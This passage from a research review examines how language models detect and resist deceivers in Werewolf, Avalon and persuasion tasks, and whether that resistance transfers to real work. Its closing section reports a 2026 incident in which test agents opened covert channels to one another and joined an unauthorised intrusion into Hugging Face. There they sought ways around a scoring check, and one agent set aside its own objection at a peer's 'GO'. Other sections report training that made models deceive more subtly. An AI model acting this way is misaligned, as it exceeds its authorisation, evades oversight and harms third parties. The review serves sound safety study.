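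Another weakness is that an adviser can build trust with good advice and then exploit it. A second recommendation rated +0.8 would raise trust from 0.66 to 0.77, enough for a model with a τ of 0.7 to start following the adviser. If the adviser then proposed something harmful that the model rated exactly 0, trust wouldn't change, and the model would still follow the advice. The experiments did not test this, because each adviser was either helpful or malicious throughout a task. A Werewolf who accuses a partner to earn trust is using a very similar strategy.

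### Calculating suspicion outside the model

A harness of this kind is harder to use in Werewolf or Avalon, where a model has to work out who is evil before it can rate any advice. Some of that work is arithmetic. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli et al., 2025) gives an example with five players, two of them evil. A team of Alice and Bob fails its quest, and so does a team of Carol and Dave. Each team must therefore have one evil player, so Eve is good. Versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters failed to deduce this. The incorrect answer quoted in the paper gives every player a 50% chance of being evil.

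Their system, GRAIL, leaves this part to a *factor graph*, a network that combines constraints and probabilities. It plays a six-player version of Avalon with two evil players and no special roles. In simplified form, the graph gives each possible assignment of roles a score:

score = C × (f₁ × q₁) × (f₂ × q₂) × … × (f₅ × q₅).

There are five pairs of terms because GRAIL knows its own role. *C* is 1 if the assignment has exactly two evil players and 0 otherwise. Each *f* is the probability of a player's assigned role given the teams, votes and quest results so far. A small neural network, trained on records of more than 100,000 games without dialogue, estimates this probability. To decide how suspicious a player is, GRAIL compares the best-scoring assignment in which that player is evil with the best-scoring one in which the player is good.

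GRAIL uses the conversation to set *q*, the probability that a player is evil. A language model processes the chat and outputs whether suspicion of each player should be higher, lower or the same, and GRAIL then sets *q* to 0.5 + β, 0.5 − β or 0.5. The language model doesn't estimate *q* directly because language models are often unreliable with numbers. β starts close to zero and grows during the game, so early talk has little effect.

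This limits how much a liar can achieve by talking. Suppose the record gives a player a 10% chance of being evil and β is 0.2. Convincing the language model that the player is more suspicious multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, which raises the probability to about 21% (ignoring the other players). The liar would need support from the votes and quest results to raise the probability above 50%.

GRAIL also proposes or approves a team only if it considers every member more likely to be good than evil. Its votes therefore can't depart from its beliefs, as Dana's did, or from the calculated probabilities, as the votes of Gao and colleagues' players often did.

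### GRAIL against models and people

GRAIL's good teams, which used GPT-4.1 to handle language, won 75% of their games against four kinds of evil team. Good teams run by the full DeepSeek-R1 won 71%, and those run by o4-mini won 40%. GRAIL won only three more games out of 80 than DeepSeek-R1, but it generated less than a tenth as much text.

The comparison also included ReCon (*recursive contemplation*), a 2023 method for resisting deception in Avalon that relies on prompts alone, taking the model through several each turn before it acts. Teams on the good side that used ReCon won 43% of their games. Replacing ReCon players with GRAIL players helped the team, and against o4-mini, two replacements raised the win rate from 25% to 65%.

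Rahimirad and colleagues then removed parts of GRAIL to see which ones mattered. With the graph alone and no information from the chat, it still won 75% of its games when a small 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote its messages. With the language model's judgement alone, it did much worse as the model got smaller. The full system did best. So in games between models, a player could often win by tracking teams and votes and ignoring what anyone said.

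Without the graph, models had to reason for themselves, and a larger one wasn't always safer. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters won less often than the 70-billion version. Rahimirad and colleagues found in the chat logs that the larger model had agreed to evil players' requests to join the team, and they attribute this to sycophancy.

In the human study, three copies of GRAIL and one person played as good against two people playing as evil. The participants were novices and didn't know AI was involved. GRAIL's side won 10 of 15 games (67%), compared with 4 of 15 (27%) when o4-mini took the three seats. The difference fell just short of significance at the usual threshold (p = 0.054). GRAIL's votes also distinguished all-good teams from teams with an evil member better than the human players' votes did.

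These votes are evidence of better detection, not just more wins. In games with people, the conversation affected GRAIL's beliefs more than in games between models, and GRAIL was less certain about who was evil. People seem to have left fewer clues in the record, or at least different ones.

GRAIL plays only the good side, so building it didn't involve training a model to lie. It is also poor at explaining its suspicions persuasively, which would be a serious handicap for a Seer. *CSP4SDG* (2025) uses a similar design for games with several special roles. In it, some events establish a player's role or rule out certain roles, while weaker evidence only changes the probabilities.

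Asking a model to write down its estimates is a simpler alternative. Zhang and colleagues had five small models keep explicit beliefs about hidden roles during Werewolf, and the village's win rate rose for all five, by 1 to 9 percentage points. Asking them to plan how to influence others was riskier, since persuasion does little to help a village that suspects the wrong player. On its own, this instruction lowered Qwen3-4B's win rate from 21% to 12%, but combined with explicit beliefs it raised the rate to 34%.

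### Learning from expert players

*Multi-agent KTO* trained a model, MaKTO, to play Werewolf in two stages. MaKTO first imitated 17 experienced players, who had recorded their reasoning and moves in 331 games. It then played against a varied group of other models. Its individual decisions were labelled desirable or unacceptable based on rules, other players' votes and a checking model, and training made the desirable ones more likely. A villager's vote for a werewolf counted as desirable even if the village later lost.

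The best evidence on detection comes from 51 games between human players, which were kept out of training. The models judged the same situations that the players had judged.

| Player | Votes for a werewolf | Sides identified correctly | Werewolf identification (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, before training | 66.5% | 63.9% | 0.552 |
| After imitating experts | 71.1% | 79.3% | 0.734 |
| MaKTO, after both stages | 73.8% | 78.4% | 0.734 |
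| Human players | 76.7% | 76.1% | 0.742 |

F1 combines the share of werewolves a player finds with the share of its accusations that are right. Almost all the improvement in identification came from imitating experts. The second stage barely changed identification and may have improved voting slightly, although a gain of 2.7 points over 484 votes could be chance. MaKTO identified sides a little more accurately than the people did but voted for werewolves a little less often.

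In live games against experienced players, MaKTO won 5 of 10 as the village and 7 of 10 as the werewolves. Ten games a side is too few to say which role it played better. But the training clearly improved its deception. When GPT-4o played the village, it made more mistakes against MaKTO's werewolves than against those of the model trained only to imitate experts. For example, GPT-4o's Witch poisoned more innocent players.

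In a test with a smaller model, training against varied opponents gave an average win rate of about 53%, compared with 48% when the model trained only against copies of itself. Labelling moves individually also worked better than labelling every move in a winning game as good.

### Learning from wins

He, Li and colleagues got much larger gains from a reward based only on winning. They trained Qwen3-4B on Werewolf and two games about secret words, Undercover and Insider, then tested it on Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon, three other hidden-role games. The opponent was Gemma-3-27B, which was considerably stronger than Qwen3-4B was before this training.

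Training Qwen3-4B to imitate stronger models' winning games raised its win rate from 33% to 57% on the training games but made almost no difference on unseen ones. Reinforcement learning then raised its win rate to 81% on the training games and to 54% on the unseen ones, up from 39% before any training.

The 54% win rate is a favourable figure because He, Li and colleagues chose the version of the model that did best on the unseen games. With further training, its win rate on those games fell to 45%, even as it improved on the training games. A second full run ended at 38%, and ten shorter runs averaged 46%. Some learning carries over to new games, but a gain of 7 points is more typical than 15.

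The trained model also voted more accurately. When it played on the majority side, the share of its votes cast against hidden opponents rose from 41% to 82% in the training games and from 38% to 64% in the unseen ones. Against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not faced in training, the majority side won 57% of its games, up from 41% after imitation alone. These gains are unlikely to come from a trick that worked only on the training opponent.

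But much of the improvement came from coordination. Seers announced their findings in 63% of cases, up from 35% after imitation. On the first day of Werewolf, all the villagers voted for the same werewolf in 37 of 60 games, up from 15, and won 36 of those 37. A villager who follows an honest Seer will vote better without getting better at spotting lies. Nobody measured whether the trained villagers kept a correct belief when a werewolf argued against it.

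### Rewarding judgement instead

Zhang and colleagues had less success using wins as the reward. Results were erratic across six games, and in Werewolf the training reward peaked at 0.88 but ended at 0.38. The exception was the Assassin in Avalon, which improved steadily while Merlin, an ordinary good player and an ordinary evil player did not. Wins were a more useful reward for the Assassin because it can win at the end by identifying Merlin, so its result depends heavily on one correct judgement.

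He, Li and colleagues may have avoided this problem by starting with imitation and playing each deal of roles eight times. They compared the eight results with one another, so a good result from an easy deal didn't count as good play. Neither study tested this explanation.

When Zhang and colleagues rewarded correct judgements directly, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at identifying players' sides in Avalon rose from about 55% to 78% during training. In Werewolf, its F1 score for finding the wolves rose from 0.42 to 0.53 on the first day and from 0.34 to 0.75 on the third. The larger gain on the third day suggests that the model had learned to use the accumulating evidence instead of only guessing better from the start. Apart from imitating experts, no other training method improved detection as clearly.

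They then trained a whole village with rewards for both judging roles and influencing votes. The village won between 72% and 96% of its games against werewolves played by nine other models, even though its F1 score for identifying roles was only 0.52 to 0.64. One trained model controlled every villager, which must have made it easier to agree on a target. Human raters gave the model's reasoning about other players an average of 2.25 out of 5, up from 1.35 before training.

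Rewarding a model for influencing other players can also help the honest side. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained the crewmates in a game like Among Us. Crewmates trained with its full method, which added a reward for their messages' effect on other players, won twice as often as those trained with reinforcement learning alone.

### Training on lost arguments

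Huang and colleagues trained models directly to resist persuasion. They collected questions that models answered correctly at first but got wrong after being shown a false argument. They then used 400 of each model's own failures to train it to recognise the rhetorical tactic and keep the right answer. They also tested a simple instruction to maintain correct answers when faced with persuasive arguments.

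The table shows robustness, the share of questions on which the model did not go from right to wrong.

| Model | No remedy | Instruction | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

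Training worked very well for GPT-4o-mini and hardly at all for the two Llama models. The instruction worked almost as well as training for GPT-4o-mini, and much better than training for both Llama models. Llama 3.3 70B could evidently resist more arguments than it usually did, but training on 400 examples didn't teach it to do so without the instruction.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training or their architecture may explain the difference. The training method may also matter, since they trained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service and the open models with QLoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights. But the method can't fully explain the difference, because Mistral also improved a great deal with QLoRA. Mistral's resistance was fragile, though, and its robustness was only 51% when the researchers also asked it to state its confidence.

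The main experiments used only false arguments, so they can't distinguish a vigilant model from one that stubbornly rejects every argument. Repeating the test with true corrections would show how much of GPT-4o-mini's 98.6% reflects vigilance.

### Better villagers and better liars

Some of these methods also train models to deceive, because the games reward deception. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a model played the Minion in One Night Werewolf, a short version of the game with a single vote. The Minion knows who the Werewolf is and tries to protect them. Rewarding the Minion for steering votes towards an innocent player raised the werewolf side's win rate for all five models, though only slightly for some. The largest increase was 48%, for DeepSeek-7B.

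After reinforcement learning, He, Li and colleagues' model deceived in a less obvious way. When playing on the hidden side, it falsely accused players it knew to be innocent in 34% of its speeches, up from 22%, while statements it knew to be factually false fell from 13% to 8%. A false accusation is safer for a liar because other players usually can't disprove it from the game record. The same shift appeared in AI-LieDar, a test in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news. After the longest training, outright lies fell from 47% to 31% of dialogues, but partial lies such as evasions rose from 27% to 45%. The share of truthful answers did not change significantly.

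This deception did not transfer to every opponent. The hidden side's win rate rose from 52% to 74% against the training opponent but stayed at 37.5% against Qwen3.8-27B. He, Li and colleagues suggest that transfer may require a more varied set of opponents. MaKTO was trained with such a set, and its werewolves won most of their games against experienced people. Varied opponents, which prepare villagers for unfamiliar liars, may therefore also make a model better at deceiving players it has not met.

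Developers can reduce this risk by training only the honest roles, or by rewarding judgement without rewarding influence. Saad and colleagues took the second approach with their Avalon detector, which learned only to read transcripts and name the evil players. Such a model gets no practice at steering votes, which also means it gets none at persuading other villagers when it has found the liar.

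## Whether resistance in games carries over to other work

People mostly need models that can shop, write code or run errands online without being talked into something harmful. Few need a model that is good at Avalon, so for most people a game is a useful test only if a model that resists liars in the game also resists them in those other tasks.

### What games and work have in common

An agent buying a used car for somebody is in much the same position as a villager in Werewolf. The seller says the car is sound, and a reviewer says the seller is a cheat. Either might have a hidden reason to lie, and the agent can't inspect the car. Both the agent and the villager have to compare what people say with the known facts and with what each speaker stands to gain. If resistance depends on general reasoning, a model that does this well in one setting should do it well in the other.

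Training offers a little evidence of carryover. He, Li and colleagues trained a small model on some hidden-role games, and it improved a little on others, but the change that appeared outside such games was in how it lied. Gains can be uneven even between games. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded models for winning, the models improved most in games with structured feedback on procedure and less in games about eliminating players or giving clues.

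*ElecTwit* (2026), a framework for studying persuasion in groups of AI agents, argues instead that games such as Among Us aren't realistic enough to show how agents would behave in the real world. It doesn't test this claim, and "realistic" could mean many things. A more specific comparison would look at what agents are told in a game but not in a job.

### What the rules give away

Werewolf gives players information that a model may lack in other work. A player knows from the start that some of the others are lying, how many of them there are, and that the rules allow it, and usually finds out who they were by the end of the game.

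The first difference, forewarning, has the best evidence. In Four Bridges, the agents almost stopped walking into the deadly room when they were told that one of them knew which room it was. In the adviser experiments, a warning about manipulation restored a little under half of the success lost to malicious advice, but it also made models reject good advice. Social deduction games always include such a warning, so their scores may overstate how well a model would resist a liar it had no reason to expect.

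The share of liars in a group determines how suspicious a listener should be to begin with. Suppose a certain kind of contradiction is ten times as likely to come from a deceiver as from an honest speaker. In a seven-player game with two Werewolves, a villager starts with odds of 1:2 that any other player is a Werewolf, and the contradiction raises them to 10:2, or 83%. If one online seller in 100 is a fraud, the same contradiction raises the odds from 1:99 to 10:99, or only 9%. A model that accused every such seller, as it would in Werewolf, would be wrong about ten times in eleven. It might still be wise to buy from somebody else, since little is lost by doing so. No experiment seems to have varied only the share of liars.

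Permission to lie affects both the model being tested and the players who lie to it. Robinson and colleagues report that some models refused certain tasks unless the prompt presented them as a game. Grok 4.5, for example, refused Web Navigation, in which the model looks for a pirated video game among sites that carry viruses. Calling a task a game can therefore change what a model is willing to do, but this doesn't show that it changes how the model judges advice.

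In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) varied whether the instructions forbade or permitted manipulation, what a model could gain from it, and how much the model needed it to succeed. Six frontier models playing sellers complied when told not to manipulate. Without that instruction, how often they misled a buyer depended mainly on how bad the product was. A seller with a good product can tell the truth, whereas a Werewolf has something to hide in every game. A buyer's agent therefore has to work out when a seller would gain from lying, and playing Werewolf gives it little practice at this.

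Zaman and colleagues also ranked the models by how much they manipulated others in five tasks: bargaining, debate, a public-goods game, sales and a committee. A model's rank in one task barely predicted its rank in another. The average correlation between rankings was 0.055, and four of the ten correlations were negative. With only six models, any single correlation is very uncertain. The tasks also measured different things, such as how far jurors' beliefs moved in the debates and whether a model lied at all in the bargaining. These results concern manipulating rather than resisting, but they are still a reason not to assume that a trait measured in one setting exists in another.

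The last difference is that players in a game learn whether they were deceived. A villager who trusted a Werewolf finds out within a few rounds, while a customer who overpaid may never know. Models that keep notes between games can learn from this feedback, and training on games relies on it. It is an open question whether a model becomes easier to fool when nobody corrects it.

### Speakers with something to sell

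*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best comparison of simple and realistic settings. The first two of its three experiments are simple in the way games are, because the text is short and the model knows what each speaker stands to gain, though none of the three is a social deduction game.

The first experiment tested whether models distinguish advice from information that nobody meant to give them. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimated the difference between the number of blue circles and the number of yellow ones. One player had easy pictures, and the other had hard ones with the same answers. After guessing, the second player either received a number as advice from the first player or "spied" the first player's real answer, and could then revise the guess.

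Both models moved further towards an answer they had spied than towards one given as advice, as people do. They also moved further when the two players shared a reward than when they competed for it. However, reasoning step by step made the models follow the other player more in every condition, including when the answer was given as advice.

In the second experiment, 16 speakers recommended something in each of three areas: finance, property and medicine. The speakers combined four characters, who differed in how close they were to the listener, with four incentives. Wu and colleagues compared the models' reactions with a rational model in which a speaker weighs two gains:

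R = λ × (listener's gain) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's gain).

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). The higher R is, the more likely the speaker is to recommend the product, and the listener uses this to infer the product's quality from a recommendation. Suppose a bad product would cost the listener 10 and earn the speaker a commission of 50. For a friend with a λ of 0.9, R is −9 + 5 = −4. The friend would tend to keep quiet about a bad product, so a recommendation from them is good evidence that the product isn't bad. For an acquaintance with a λ of 0.5, R is −5 + 25 = 20. The acquaintance would recommend even a bad product, so the listener learns little from the recommendation.

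Each language model rated how far it trusted each character, how attractive each incentive was, and how good the recommended option was. Wu and colleagues used the first two ratings to predict the third. The correlation between the predicted and actual ratings was 0.91 for GPT-4o, 0.88 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.79 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For small models, it ranged from 0.29 to 0.61.

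The three reasoning models did worse than the leading non-reasoning ones, which fits poorly with the view that better reasoning improves resistance. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini scored about 0.7. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.33, scoring 0.79 when it received the recommendation itself and −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received it. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the comparison may not hold for current ones.

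A high correlation here means that a model's opinions follow from its own trust ratings, whether or not the trust was deserved. A model that mistook a swindler for a friend and then believed the swindler would score well. In Werewolf, a villager makes the same mistake by trusting a wolf and therefore accepting the wolf's accusations.

### From tidy examples to real advertising

In the third experiment, Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed brand and product names, and asked three of the same models for the same three kinds of rating. Across 12 combinations of model and prompt, the correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.19, with an average of 0.06. Adding a sentence asking the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised all 12 correlations, eight of them significantly, but the average was still only 0.18 and the highest was 0.31.

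Wu and colleagues suggest that the extra material in a real advert distracts the models. As evidence, they report higher correlations for the shortest quarter of the transcripts than for the longest, such as 0.39 compared with 0 for GPT-4o with one prompt. This evidence is shaky because six of the 24 correlations in the comparison are zero to about 15 decimal places, which looks more like a calculation error than a finding.

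Differences in experimental design may also explain some of the drop. In the second experiment, the speakers differed greatly in trustworthiness and incentive, and the model rated all 16 in one conversation, which made the contrasts easy to see. In the third, every speaker was a YouTube channel with a paid sponsorship, and the model rated each in a separate conversation. When speakers differ less, correlations fall even if the listener is equally careful.

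But the ranking of the three models also reversed. GPT-4o followed the rational model best in the controlled examples and, on average, worst in the adverts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from last to first. Three models would reverse order by chance one time in six, so this is only a hint. If the pattern held for more models, a controlled test would be a poor guide to which model to trust with real advertising.

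### Persuaded on one subject, at work on another

Persuasion in a game does harm at the next vote, whereas an agent at work may carry the effects of a conversation into an unrelated task. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested this by arguing with an agent about a controversial subject, such as climate engineering, using arguments written by a different model, and then giving the agent a coding problem or a topic to research online. The agent had to say whether it agreed, restate the position in its own words and name a consideration it would apply in future. In a comparison condition, the agent had a neutral conversation with the same structure.

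After the persuasive conversation, agents spent 56% longer on web research (96 seconds compared with 61) and visited 16% more domains. In the coding task, they took about half as long and made larger revisions.

It is doubtful whether persuasion caused this. Jeong and colleagues also ran agents that had no conversation, and the persuaded agents behaved more like those agents than like the neutral group.

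| Measure | No conversation | Neutral | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research time (seconds) | 83 | 61 | 96 |
| Domains visited | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Coding time (seconds) | 21 | 51 | 25 |
| Average revision size | 8.3 | 5.0 | 7.9 |

The neutral conversation differs from the others on all four measures, so part of the effect may come from its content. Agents that rejected the argument changed their web research in much the same way as those that accepted it.

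Jeong and colleagues then asked whether the agents that were easiest to persuade also changed most in their later work. They found no reliable link on any measure (p-values from 0.083 to 0.854). If there is no link, testing how easily a model changes its mind in conversation can't predict how conversation will affect its later work.

The measurements were probably too noisy to settle the point. The main model, GPT-4.1 nano, lastingly changed its opinion in 52% of trials without any persuasive tactic and in 63–69% of trials with one. It also did research poorly, averaging about 2.4 domains when told to use at least five websites. The arguments were unrelated to the tasks, so the trials did not test how the agent would respond to a deceiver trying to make it do its work badly.

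### A go-ahead from another agent

In July 2026, AI agents influenced one another outside any experiment on persuasion. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on models that were supposed to work in isolation. The agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and many joined an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but objected to its own plan. It reasoned that its task did not cover the company and that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". It paused, but another agent then wrote GO on the shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent welcomed this as "GO authorization" and went ahead.

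The sender was another agent, with no power to authorise anything. But the word had influence on the board, where agents had developed conventions such as HOLD, STOP and VETO to avoid interfering with each other. OpenAI concludes that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents, and is building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

This looks like misplaced trust, because the agent had already reached the right judgement and the message gave it no new evidence about whether the action was acceptable. The agent may instead have wanted to act all along and used the message as an excuse. Its written reasoning is consistent with both explanations.

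*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the evaluation group METR carried out with Redwood Research, reports that about 700 of the approximately 1,200 agents that used the message board joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined.

METR's evidence only partly supports Robinson and colleagues' description of the incident as a few malicious agents persuading the others. METR had an AI tool label the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason for each. The tool labelled 97 as wanting to learn how their test would be scored, 25 as following an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. Most therefore had a reason of their own to join, whether or not anyone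 pressed them.

That reason rested partly on a mistake that the board helped to spread. The agents believed that a scorer would read their records and reject any answer they got by cheating, so they spent days looking for ways around this check. OpenAI's test had no such check. The idea came from a published paper about the test, and the agents who passed it on seem to have believed it. A round of Werewolf would have ended and shown the agents that they were wrong, but nothing in this test corrected them.

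Some agents also gave in to direct pressure. One had promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, then tried to put it off. When another agent urged it to keep its promise, it decided that "continuity and fairness says go". METR couldn't confirm that it ran the experiment.

Others refused to take part, and a few restrained their peers. One agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. The outcome was better than in the GO case, but an agent that simply defers to its peers would accept both the veto and the go-ahead, while a vigilant one would accept only the veto.

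A single case like this shows that a capable model can state a sound objection and still go ahead after another agent tells it to, but not how often that happens or whether the agent would have gone ahead without the message. The circumstances were also unusual, since many of the tasks were impossible, the agents ran with reduced safeguards, and most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. In a later test, OpenAI found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. METR's counts are also limited because its investigators left much of the reading to AI tools that they call often unreliable, and a small part of the record was missing.

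### The missing comparison

No study seems to have measured the same models' resistance both to deceivers in a social deduction game and to persuasion or fraud outside one. A few models appear in separate studies of the two settings. GPT-5.6 Sol did fairly well in the Avalon tests and in Four Bridges, and agents running on it took part in the July incident. It is unknown whether anyone persuaded those agents to take part.

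The closest evidence to a direct comparison comes from a questionnaire that He, Huang and colleagues used to place models between "persuasive" and "compliant". It covers six areas of ordinary life, including marketing and negotiation. The more compliant models identified 44–53% of roles correctly in Werewolf, compared with 35–42% for the more persuasive ones. But the questionnaire measures only self-reported behavior, and nobody tried to deceive the models while they answered. Compliance may even be a weakness in other work, because listening to others helps in a village where most players are honest but could do harm when the only adviser is malicious.

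A proper comparison would give each model the same set of liars and honest speakers in both settings, and record its belief and its choice before and after each argument. It would need many models, because unreliable scores hide real correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability in the game × reliability outside it).

Reliability, or how well two versions of the same test agree, was only about 0.5 for deception in Mini-Mafia when Costa and Vicente changed the prompt. If resistance scores were equally unreliable in games and in other work, a true correlation of 0.5 would be measured as 0.25, and researchers would need about 120 models for an 80% chance of detecting it. Averaging four differently worded versions of each test would raise the reliability to about 0.8 and reduce the number of models needed to about 50. Researchers would also have to control for general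 ability, since a strong model may do well in both settings for reasons unrelated to resistance.

A training experiment would need far fewer models and give a clearer answer. Researchers could train some copies of a model to judge roles in social deduction games and train other copies for just as long on games without deception. Both groups would then do practical tasks with helpful and malicious advisers, sometimes after a warning that some advisers may be malicious. If the first group rejected more bad advice and still accepted good advice, resistance would have carried over. If it did so only after a warning, the model would have learned to handle liars it expects, but an employer would still have to tell it when to expect them.
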